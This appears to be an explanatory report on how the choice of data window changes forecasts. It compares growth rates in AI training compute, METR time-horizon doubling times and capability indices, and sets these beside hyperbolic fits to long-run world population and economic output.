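The fastest and slowest growth rates in the table would give forecasts about 570-fold apart after six years. Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of past growth and as the baseline for the near future, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

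It also explained that it set the 9.5x aside because language models started far behind the largest systems and then caught up. GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in the series, used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP in June 2018. An image-recognition model from the month before had used almost 500 times as much. Two years later, GPT-3 was at the frontier. While a group of models is catching up, its training compute has to grow faster than the frontier, but it can't keep doing so once the group gets there. That is a sound reason to start a language-model window in 2020, and it could have been given in 2020, regardless of the growth rate that resulted.

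The growth estimate also depends on how "frontier" is defined. With the same data and dates, Epoch AI's old threshold for large models gives 3.7x a year since 2010, while its newer ten-largest rule gives 5.3x. Epoch AI preferred the newer rule because outliers and small models affect it less. Any cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20 gives between 5.15x and 5.44x a year, so the choice of ten matters little.

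### Looking for the breaks

Epoch AI fitted four shapes to each series: a single exponential, a kinked line whose slope changes at some date, a broken line that can also jump at that date, and a hyperbola. It tried every date that left at least ten models on each side and kept the best. It then compared the shapes in three ways.

- The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, scores how well a curve fits and adds a penalty for each extra parameter. Lower is better, and by convention a gap of more than ten points is strong evidence.
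- Cross-validation splits the data into ten parts, fits the curve to nine of them, measures the error on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test.
- The bootstrap draws 1,000 new samples at random from the data, with repeats allowed, and refits everything each time. The spread of the results shows how much an answer depends on a few particular models.

For notable models, no shape clearly beat the single exponential. BIC favoured the exponential over the kinked line by about six points, though the kinked line did better in 42% of the bootstrap samples. Cross-validation slightly favoured the hyperbola. When Epoch AI allowed a kink, the bootstrap interval for its date ran from November 2013 to October 2023, and the interval for growth afterwards ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year. The kink can land so late that the final slope depends on a handful of models. The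 data neither show nor rule out an acceleration among notable models.

The result was much clearer for frontier models, whose growth in training compute slowed at some point in the last decade. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kinked line fit better than the exponential by about 21 BIC points, and it fit better in every bootstrap sample. With them, the margin was about 38 points.

The date of that slowdown, and the growth rate after it, are much less certain. The best date for the kink was January 2018, but the interval ran from October 2016 to August 2019. Allowing a jump as well moved the best date to August 2018 and widened the interval to September 2014 through June 2020. The growth rate since the break depends on the same choices:

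| | Kinked line | Line with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 4.2x | 4.8x |
| With AlphaGo Master and Zero | 3.3x | 4.35x |

The line with a jump scores better on BIC when the AlphaGo systems are included, but the kinked line scores better, by less than two points, when they are excluded. Epoch AI said that neither the growth rates nor the date of the slowdown was robust, and preferred to summarise recent frontier growth as 4x a year.

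Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that before 2018 researchers were using far less compute than they could have, and caught up quickly by moving from a few chips to many. Past about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters. OpenAI's history of the period supports this. In 2012 to 2014 most results used between one and eight graphics chips, and by 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. Chip counts could not keep growing that fast for long. If the explanation is right, windows that include the years before 2018 overstate later growth.

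### Checking the trends against later models

Epoch AI tested its method by asking what the method would have predicted before GPT-3. In data ending in June 2020, training compute had grown 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP, those rates give the following predictions for the two largest models that Epoch AI had estimates for in 2024.

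| Growth rate | GPT-4, March 2023 | Google's Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2x a year | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 6.9x a year | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

Both models fell inside the range, but the range for Gemini Ultra was 15-fold wide after only three and a half years and would not have helped anyone decide which sample to trust. The average of the two rates on a logarithmic scale, 4.7x a year, would have predicted both models to within about 50%, though two models are a small test.

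Epoch AI also reported that growth of 4x to 5x a year, starting from GPT-3, comes close to the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. This is weaker evidence for that growth rate than it sounds, because the data used to estimate the rate include both models.

The 3.4-month doubling trend, at 11.5x a year, misses by a much larger margin. Extended from AlphaGo Zero's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017, it reaches about 10^33 FLOP by December 2026. That is two million times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4, which is still the largest training run with a public estimate, according to Epoch AI. On Grok 4's release date, the trend line was at 5 × 10^31 FLOP, 100,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

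The developers of the strongest 2026 models have not disclosed their compute, so larger runs may well exist. If the largest runs had kept growing 5x a year since Grok 4, the biggest would now be about 5 × 10^27, and the trend would still be about 200,000 times too high. A line starting from the revised figure for AlphaGo Zero is also far too high, reaching 3 × 10^30.

No one could carry out the run of 10^33 operations that the trend predicts. The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of that. At 40%, the centre would need about 50,000 years to finish the run. In early 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology projected the cost of continuing the 3.4-month trend and concluded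 that the trend could not last.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The 4x to 5x figure has held. Epoch AI has since published three estimates with different start dates.

| Window | Sample | Growth per year | 90% interval or similar range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to September 2025 | 428 notable models | 4.7x | 4.3x to 5.2x |
| From 2018 | Frontier models | 4.2x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| From 2020 | Five largest language models at release | 5x | 4x to 6x |

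The first of these gives 4.4x a year in its headline and 4.7x in its regression table. For frontier models, Epoch AI tried start years from 2017 to 2019 and samples of the top 5, 10 and 15, and the results hardly changed. The 5x estimate appears in the November 2026 edition of its trends page, which gives a doubling time of 5.2 months. Over six years, growth of 5x a year leads to nearly three times as much compute as growth of 4.2x, but that difference is small compared with the gap between OpenAI's trend and later estimates. As a rough check, Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier, which works out to 4.2x a year.

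These windows do not really run up to the present, though. Grok 4 came out 17 months ago, and developers have disclosed so little since then that the record has few compute figures for the largest training runs after mid-2025. A slowdown or acceleration in 2026 would barely show in the data.

OpenAI's flagship models show how the spacing of observations affects measured growth. Each of the early GPT models was about 100 times larger than the one before. At that rate per release, GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI news publication Transformer. GPT-5 was the first in the series to break the pattern, but growth per year had already fallen a long way because the gaps between releases had been getting longer.

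| Step | Increase in compute | Months between releases | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 106x | 8.5 | about 700x |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 163x | 15.5 | about 50x |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 68x | 33.5 | 4.5x |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10x | 23.5 | 3.2x |

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI fitted a line to five flagship GPT models and estimated that their training compute grew 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4x to 63x. It advised against using the figure because it came from so few models and because a trend with slowing growth fitted them better.

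The inputs to training give some idea of what the missing months may hold. Epoch AI attributes frontier growth since 2018 to faster chips (1.4x a year), more chips (1.7x) and longer training runs (1.5x). The product of these is slightly less than the measured total because developers do not report all three for every model. Since 2024, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year, more slowly than the largest training runs and down from about 6x in 2023. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. That spending also covers experiments and serving customers, so it is only a loose guide to the size of the largest run.

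If the largest runs grow 5x a year while the supply of new chips grows 2.5x, those runs must use a rising share of the chips or last longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 2.5x a year from faster and more numerous chips, unless developers added chips more quickly.

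## Have AI capabilities sped up, or does it depend on where counting starts?

Estimates of recent growth in training compute hardly change when the start date moves by a year or two, but trends in scores on AI capability tests depend much more on the start date. METR's time horizons double every 196 days when measured from 2019 and every 89 days when measured from 2024. Most measures show faster progress since 2024, but forecasters disagree about how much faster and whether the pace will last.

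### How METR turns pass rates into a trend

METR gives each AI system about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, drawn from about 80 families of similar problems. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a system typically attempts each task eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR also pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate.

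It then fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance that a system passes a task as a function of how long the task takes people. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the system's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With a horizon of four hours and β = 1, a system passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

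Actual results are less regular than the curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates the trend by taking the systems that set a record when they came out, plotting the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and fitting a straight line. The first edition of the measure had 17 record-setters and the second has 11, so a line that starts in 2024 is fitted to very few systems. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and said the trend may have accelerated in 2024. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that only six data points supported this possible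 acceleration.

### Doubling times by window and edition

In January 2026 METR released a second edition with more tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the two editions and gives confidence intervals for some of the figures.

| Window | First edition (2025) | Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
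| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks because both lines start from the same three points. METR did not retest any system from before 2023, so the newer line includes the first edition's figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. All these figures also predate March 2026, when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

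METR published newer measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The Information, a technology news outlet, put the new doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). That looks like a slowdown next to the 89 days measured from 2024 but a speed-up next to the 131 days measured from 2023, so readers need to know the new figure's start date to interpret it.

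News coverage tends to leave out the start date. Faisal says METR's original chart shows a doubling about every four months, but the original paper's headline figure was seven months. Four months is close to the second edition's figure for growth since 2023.

### What the window changed and what the new tasks changed

Comparing the two columns roughly separates the effect of the start date from that of the new tasks. On the same tasks, moving the start from 2023 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by about a third in both editions. With the same start date, switching to the new tasks shortens it by about a fifth, so the start date matters more. The first edition's growth rate since 2023 is 4.6x a year. The later start date alone raises it to 10x, the new tasks alone raise it to 6.9x, and both together raise it to 17x.

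The new tasks made the line steeper because they lowered the early points and raised the late ones. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. In the first edition, the estimates rose from 5.4 minutes for the earliest GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, or 5.7 doublings. In the second, they rose from 3.5 minutes to 320, or 6.5 doublings over the same period.

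METR changed its testing software at the same time, but that had little effect. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old tasks and software, 116 minutes with the new tasks and old software, and 119 minutes with the new tasks and new software.

METR warns against treating the gap between 165 and 131 days as noise, even though the newer figure falls inside the older one's interval. That interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but the two editions share most of theirs, so chance alone should have moved the result much less. METR attributes the gap to the new tasks, which come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so have a slightly different trend. It considers the new set better, but it had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so the difference is partly a result of which tasks were ready.

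### How far errors in the human times affect the trend

METR's time horizons depend on human completion times, which METR treats as exact. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and doubling times.

| Result | Effect of the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Doubling times | less than 10% in every variation |
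| Width of the horizons' confidence intervals | 14% wider |
| Horizons, if all human times are off by the typical difference between people | 2.3 times higher or lower |
| Horizons, if failed human attempts also count | 28% to 47% higher |

Doubling times hardly change because most of these errors affect every system in about the same proportion. If all the horizons are 40% too low, correcting them shifts the whole line up on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. METR's average leaves out failed attempts. Counting them raises the horizons because someone who gives up after three hours would need more than three hours to finish the task.

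Another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, produced a similar result when it allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Its estimates of time horizons at 80% success fell by roughly a factor of ten, but its forecast dates for later milestones moved by no more than about a year.

An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it bends the trend line. One such error would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the newest systems' horizons too low. ErnestScribbler could not test for this. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Writing for METR nine months after the original paper came out, one of its lead researchers passed on a colleague's warning that a systematic error in the other long tasks could lead METR to misjudge the acceleration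 in 2025.

Overestimating how long the long tasks take people distorts the trend more over a short window than a long one. If those tasks really take people half as long as METR thinks, the newest horizons are twice as high as they should be, which adds one doubling. That makes little difference between GPT-2, with a horizon of at most a few seconds, and Opus 4.5, because there are at least 12 doublings between them. It matters more since GPT-4, a period with only 6.5. The researcher still stands by the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, as the paper's most important result.

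The easy stretch that Fithian found, between tasks of about 2 and 30 minutes, also affects recent windows. On METR's figures, GPT-4 started near the bottom of that stretch, and about three of the 6.5 doublings since then fell within it. That would make progress in any window starting in 2023 look faster than it should. But progress did not slow once systems left the stretch. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling about every 113 days, though this rate is based on only two systems.

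### Cotra's forecast after ten months

In January 2026, Cotra relied on the trend since 2019 to forecast a 24-hour software horizon by the end of the year. By March, that forecast already looked too low. By 20 November, recent systems including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week, according to The Information's account in Faisal. That is around 40 hours, which was Cotra's 80th percentile and close to the top of the forecast range.

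The same year is also a fair test of the windows, because METR had published all of its doubling times by the end of January. The table starts from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025 and projects it forward one year.

| Doubling time | Window and edition | Growth in a year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | from 2019 | 3.6x | 19 hours |
| 165 days | from 2023, first edition | 4.6x | 25 hours |
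| 131 days | from 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 6.9x | 37 hours |
| 109 days | from 2024, first edition | 10x | 54 hours |
| 89 days | from 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 17x | 93 hours |

The window starting in 2023 came closest to the reported horizon on the new tasks. The longest window gave half that horizon, and the shortest gave more than twice as much. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours is almost exactly what a 165-day doubling time gives, so the adjustment for a faster recent pace was in the right direction but too small.

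One result isn't enough to determine which window is best. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that first cast doubt on Cotra's forecast, was too imprecise to distinguish 25 hours from 54. METR has since added longer tasks, so the November figure comes from a different test than the one Cotra forecast. GPT-6 Astra came out before the November report, so it followed Opus 4.5 by less than a year, which slightly favours the faster rates.

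Opinions on this have changed quickly. In August 2025, Greenblatt concluded that progress that year was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments that AI systems would have eight-hour horizons by then, because developers were greatly expanding a newer kind of training, but GPT-5 had just scored a little over two hours. By January 2026, METR's estimate of the rate of progress from 2024 onward was more than twice as fast as its long-run trend.

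### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) asked which curve would have predicted later results best. It used four measures of AI capability.

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one scale.
- METR's time horizons, from the second edition, enter on a logarithmic scale.
- A mathematics index combines several contests and problem sets.
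- An index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, gives each system five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

To build the mathematics index, Epoch AI had to compare systems that had taken different tests, so it used a model from educational testing. In this model, the chance that system i answers question j correctly is σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)), where θ_i is the system's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, a_j is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The model can place a system that has answered only hard questions on the same scale as one that has answered only easy ones.

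Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, t is time in years and y is the score.

| Curve | Form | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | constant pace |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | one pace for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a possible jump between them |
| Kinked line | a line whose slope can change once | a new pace after some date |
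| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | pace eventually rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | infinite at t₀ |

Because METR's horizons are already on a logarithmic scale, a straight line here means ordinary exponential growth in hours.

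For the kinked line, a program picks the best date for the change of slope and keeps the kink only if it has a better BIC than a straight line, much as in Epoch AI's compute study. The reasoning split needs no estimated date because each system's line depends only on whether it is a reasoning model.

Epoch AI then tested the curves with a series of hindcasts, adding one observation to the fitted data each time until none were left. The first forecasts used data up to January 2024 for METR's horizons and up to June 2024 for the ECI. The main score was the average error over the next six months, a period Epoch AI had chosen beforehand. Epoch AI also removed observations one at a time to see whether the ranking would change. Any curve that beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of those trials counted as one of the best.

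Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, compared with a straight line from 2023. Across those three, the best fit came from treating reasoning models separately, with a one-off jump followed by improvement two to three times as fast as that of other models. For any single measure, several of the accelerating curves also fit well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The results were similar when it used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and when it filled in the days between releases so that more frequent launches would not look like faster progress.

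WeirdML was the exception, and a straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. It adds that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

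The one-off jump matters for choosing a start date. For example, an invented index might rise 7 points a year for two years, jump by 6 points, and then rise 14 points a year for two more. The table gives the slope of a line from each start date to the end.

| Start of the line | Points per year |
|---|---|
| Two years before the jump | 12 |
| One year before the jump | 13.7 |
| Just before the jump | 17 |
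| Just after the jump | 14 |

A trend line that starts just before the jump is steeper than the index was before or after it, because the line spreads the jump over the following years. Reasoning models appeared in the second half of 2024, so the jump falls near the start of METR's window from 2024. This is a likely reason the 89-day rate forecast too much for 2026. It may also explain why, on the first edition's tasks, METR's 109-day rate from 2024 is faster than Greenblatt's separate rates for 2024 (185 days) and 2025 (135 days). A jump between two periods can cause this, although METR's record also includes a few later models.

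Epoch AI's test has a weakness. Epoch AI decided to separate reasoning models from the rest in 2026, after seeing when progress had sped up, and a forecaster in early 2024 could not have made that split. Testing on later data guards against a curve that fits noise, but it doesn't remove the advantage of knowing which curves to try. Epoch AI also concedes that the "reasoning" label is imprecise, because over the same few months developers began to use more computing power on each answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that pass a check.

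### The Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026

The ECI has continued to climb since the study. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its 11 November newsletter, it reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the index rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year.

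That rate depends heavily on the last score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 166, while the November newsletter gives it as 169. That three-point difference would move the 15-month rate by more than two points a year. The mix of tests matters too. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index, but its 164 in software engineering trailed Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

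Whether progress sped up again in 2026 depends on the measure. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onward, predicted the next piece of text in a fixed sample of the company's code before they were trained as assistants. METR estimates that the prediction error has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, depending on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, explains the estimate. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a break in its trend at that time.

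METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to reach an answer. Improving at this can raise benchmark scores while barely changing prediction error. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that large-scale reinforcement learning had produced big capability gains, including on the ECI, with almost no change in prediction error.

The comparison period also makes the OpenAI figure larger. Anthropic's error also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's error was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The ratio of new pace to old pace becomes very large when the old pace is close to zero. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a third comparison, in which METR found that Anthropic's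 progress on an internal version of the ECI was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

### A new training process or a one-off gain

The argument for starting the window in 2024 is that developers changed how they train models. They began using reinforcement learning at scale on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the resulting models formed a new trend on three of Epoch AI's four measures. A forecaster could identify that change without looking at the doubling times. Kaplan's observation also supports a 2024 start, because a method that raises capability without lowering prediction error does something the older training did not. The pace has also stayed above the long trend. Extending the trend from 2019 gave a forecast of 19 hours for November 2026, and METR reported about 40.

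The case for the long window is that the speedup, though real, may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on compute. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a developer's compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, it reaches 39% of the total after four years and nearly all of it after five. From then on, it can grow only as fast as the total. The training compute of language models caught up with the frontier in the same way.

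Epoch AI's result is consistent with both views. Epoch AI found a jump followed by a steeper slope. A pure one-off gain would give a jump followed by the old slope, but the slope would also be steeper while the catching up was still under way. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is equivalent to 10x a year, the same pace the post gave early in the year, so the slowdown expected in the post had not appeared in METR's measurements by then.

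Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks are the wrong series to extend. OpenAI and Google have published data on AI performance on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the time horizons inferred from ECI scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. The gap in level, about five doublings, is hard to explain away. The gap in growth is weaker evidence, because METR's long-run trend would give less than one doubling in four months.

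For close milestones, the choice of window now matters less than it did. METR's original paper projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around 2030. From 40 hours in November 2026, that is about two doublings away. The horizon would get there in late December 2027 if it doubles every 196 days, and in May 2027 if it doubles every 89 days. The gap is wider for a working year, about 2,000 hours, which the same two rates put at December 2029 and April 2028. These dates assume that the measure is still meaningful at such lengths. METR's tasks are all self-contained, but its lead researcher points out that most months-long projects require people to work with others.

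## Do ten thousand years of economic output point to an explosion?

The AI trends in the last two sections rest mostly on data since 2010. Records of world population and output go back much further, and forecasters use them to ask whether growth could speed up again as much as it did in the industrial revolution. Curves fitted to these records reach infinity in 2004, 2026, 2047, 2175 or 3130, depending on the window, the series and the type of curve.

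### A forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. According to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, they picked Friday 13 November as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. That day passed last month, with world population at a little over 8 billion.

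Their formula raises the number of years left until late 2026 to the power 0.99, then divides 179 billion by the result. The table compares it with the population figures in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind the 2047 forecast.

| Year | 1960 formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
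| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 6.9 billion |
| 2019 | 23 billion | 7.6 billion |

Population stayed ahead of the formula for about thirty years. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", but the growth rate had been falling since its peak in 1968. Comparing growth rates would have exposed the problem much earlier than comparing totals, which would have shown nothing wrong until the 1990s.

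### Why a rising growth rate gives a finite date

The forecast follows from the assumption that growth speeds up with size. If y is the size of the population or the economy, the assumption is

growth rate = s·y^B,

where s and B are constants. B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, the growth rate is always s, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

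The growth rate is the yearly change divided by the size, so the yearly change is dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). Dividing both sides by y^(1+B) and integrating from a starting size y₀ gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t.

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year. If B is above 0, it reaches zero when t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B). The left-hand side is 1 divided by y^B, which can only be zero if y is infinite. Because s·y₀^B is the growth rate at the start, which we can call g, the waiting time simplifies to

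years until explosion = 1/(B·g).

An economy now growing 3% a year would explode after 33 years if B were 1, after 67 years if B were 0.5, and after 333 years if B were 0.1. Any positive B gives a finite date, and a smaller B gives a later one.

Economists have reason to expect a positive B because one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so a larger economy can produce more ideas and apply each of them more widely. In Roodman's example, labour, capital, skills and technology all double. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output quadruples. The economy can then reinvest four times as much, which triples every input in the next round and raises output ninefold. Standard growth models produce steady growth instead because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy.

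### When the hyperbolic pattern began and ended

The economist Michael Kremer tested this law in 1993 on population estimates going back a million years. He assumed that for most of history people lived near subsistence and any gain in output soon led to more people, so he could use population as a proxy for the size of the economy. According to Roodman, Kremer's estimate of B was 1.22 for data ending in 1960, just before birth rates began to fall around the world. That end date is reasonable for testing a theory about growth before the fall in fertility, but poor for forecasting because it leaves out the decades in which the theory stopped working.

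Yakovenko fitted population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 with an equation that combines two kinds of growth:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C.

The first term is growth at a constant rate, and the second is the law with B = 1. While the population N is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As N rises, the second term dominates and the curve rises toward infinity. No single pair of constants fits the whole record.

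| Period | Pattern | Where the fitted curve goes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | exponential, doubling about every 1,900 years | no explosion |
| 10,000 BCE to 1700 | slowly accelerating | infinity in 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | close to hyperbolic | infinity in 2030 |
| 1700 to 2023, with a cap on growth | hyperbolic, then slowing | a peak in 2030 |

Von Foerster and colleagues had argued that their date hardly depended on when the record ended. They estimated that the evidence available to Charlemagne would have given it to within 300 years, and the evidence available to Elizabeth I to within 110. Yakovenko's curve for the years up to 1700 misses by 1,100 years. The two studies use different data and slightly different curves, so the comparison is imperfect, but the gap suggests that the early evidence fixed the date much less precisely than von Foerster's group believed.

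Yakovenko's two curves cross in 1693, when the speed of population growth roughly quadruples. Yakovenko attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, but 1693 seems too early for fossil fuels. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, discussing his essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), pointed out that coal mattered little to growth before the 19th century.

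The capped curve has population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030. The World Bank's figure for 2023 was 8.06 billion, and the world was adding about 80 million people a year in 2019. At roughly that pace, population passed the predicted peak around 2025. It could still peak in 2030, but the predicted level was probably too low.

### Roodman's model of random growth

Most of these studies draw a smooth curve and treat the distance from each observation to the curve as an error. History doesn't work that way, because a plague or an early invention changes the starting point for everything that follows. Roodman therefore built chance into the growth process itself:

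dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW.

Y is gross world product. The equation gives its change over a very short time and has three parts:

- s·Y^(1+B) is the growth law from above, in which a larger economy grows faster.
- δ·Y is a constant percentage gain or loss, such as the decay of skills and buildings.
- The last term is a random shock. dW is a tiny random step whose variance adds up to 1 over each year, and σ sets how large the shocks are.

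Defining X as Y^(−B) turns this into an equation that the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951 and that financial economists also use. Output becomes infinite when X reaches zero. Feller's solution gives the probability of any later level of output from any earlier one, whether the gap is one year or 5,000. Roodman could therefore choose the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the recorded history most probable, even though the observations are unevenly spaced. The median explosion year is the year by which output has become infinite in half of the simulated futures.

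The solution works only because the model ties the size of the shocks to B, and Roodman warns that this may misstate how random economic history has been. The model also has only one variable, so it can't represent population growth offsetting gains in income, which is how economists usually explain the long period of near-constant living standards.

### Four windows on the same history

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the record, which differ in their start date and in the spacing of observations after 1950. The fourth column below gives the world economy's 2019 growth rate under the growth law, calculated from Roodman's fitted constants.

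| Start | Data after 1950 | B | Growth implied for 2019 | Median explosion year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | yearly | 0.52 | 4.9% | 2060 | 9 years |
| 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 | 8.5% | 2041 | 7 years |
| 10,000 BCE | yearly | 0.43 | 4.4% | 2073 | 14 years |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 | 7.1% | 2047 | 8 years |

The median year varies by 32 years across the four windows, although all of them end in 2019. Every version fits better than a constant-growth model, by a wide statistical margin. This is very strong evidence that growth has been faster in recent centuries than in ancient times, but it doesn't show that the growth rate is still rising.

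The economy grew 2.9% in 2019, but every version of the fitted law puts that year's growth 1.5 to 3 times as high, which is much of the reason the predicted explosion dates are so soon. If B is 0.55 and growth starts from the actual 2.9%, the formula 1/(B·g) puts the explosion about 63 years after 2019, in the early 2080s.

The start date has a bigger effect on what the model implies about the past. With the million-year window and yearly data, 98% of histories simulated from the beginning never take off. Roodman suggests that human success may have been a fluke, which people exist to notice only because it happened, or that the model may be wrong to use the same constants before and after the development of language. When the model starts in 10,000 BCE and uses ten-yearly data, the chance of never exploding is less than one in a billion. Roodman mildly prefers this version.

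### Why the spacing matters as much as the start

Moving the start from a million years ago to 10,000 BCE delays the predicted explosion by 13 years with yearly data and by six years with ten-yearly data. Switching from yearly to ten-yearly data brings it forward by 19 years if the data start a million years ago and by 26 years if they start in 10,000 BCE. In this case, the spacing of the data for the last 70 years affects the predicted date more than including the first 990,000 years does.

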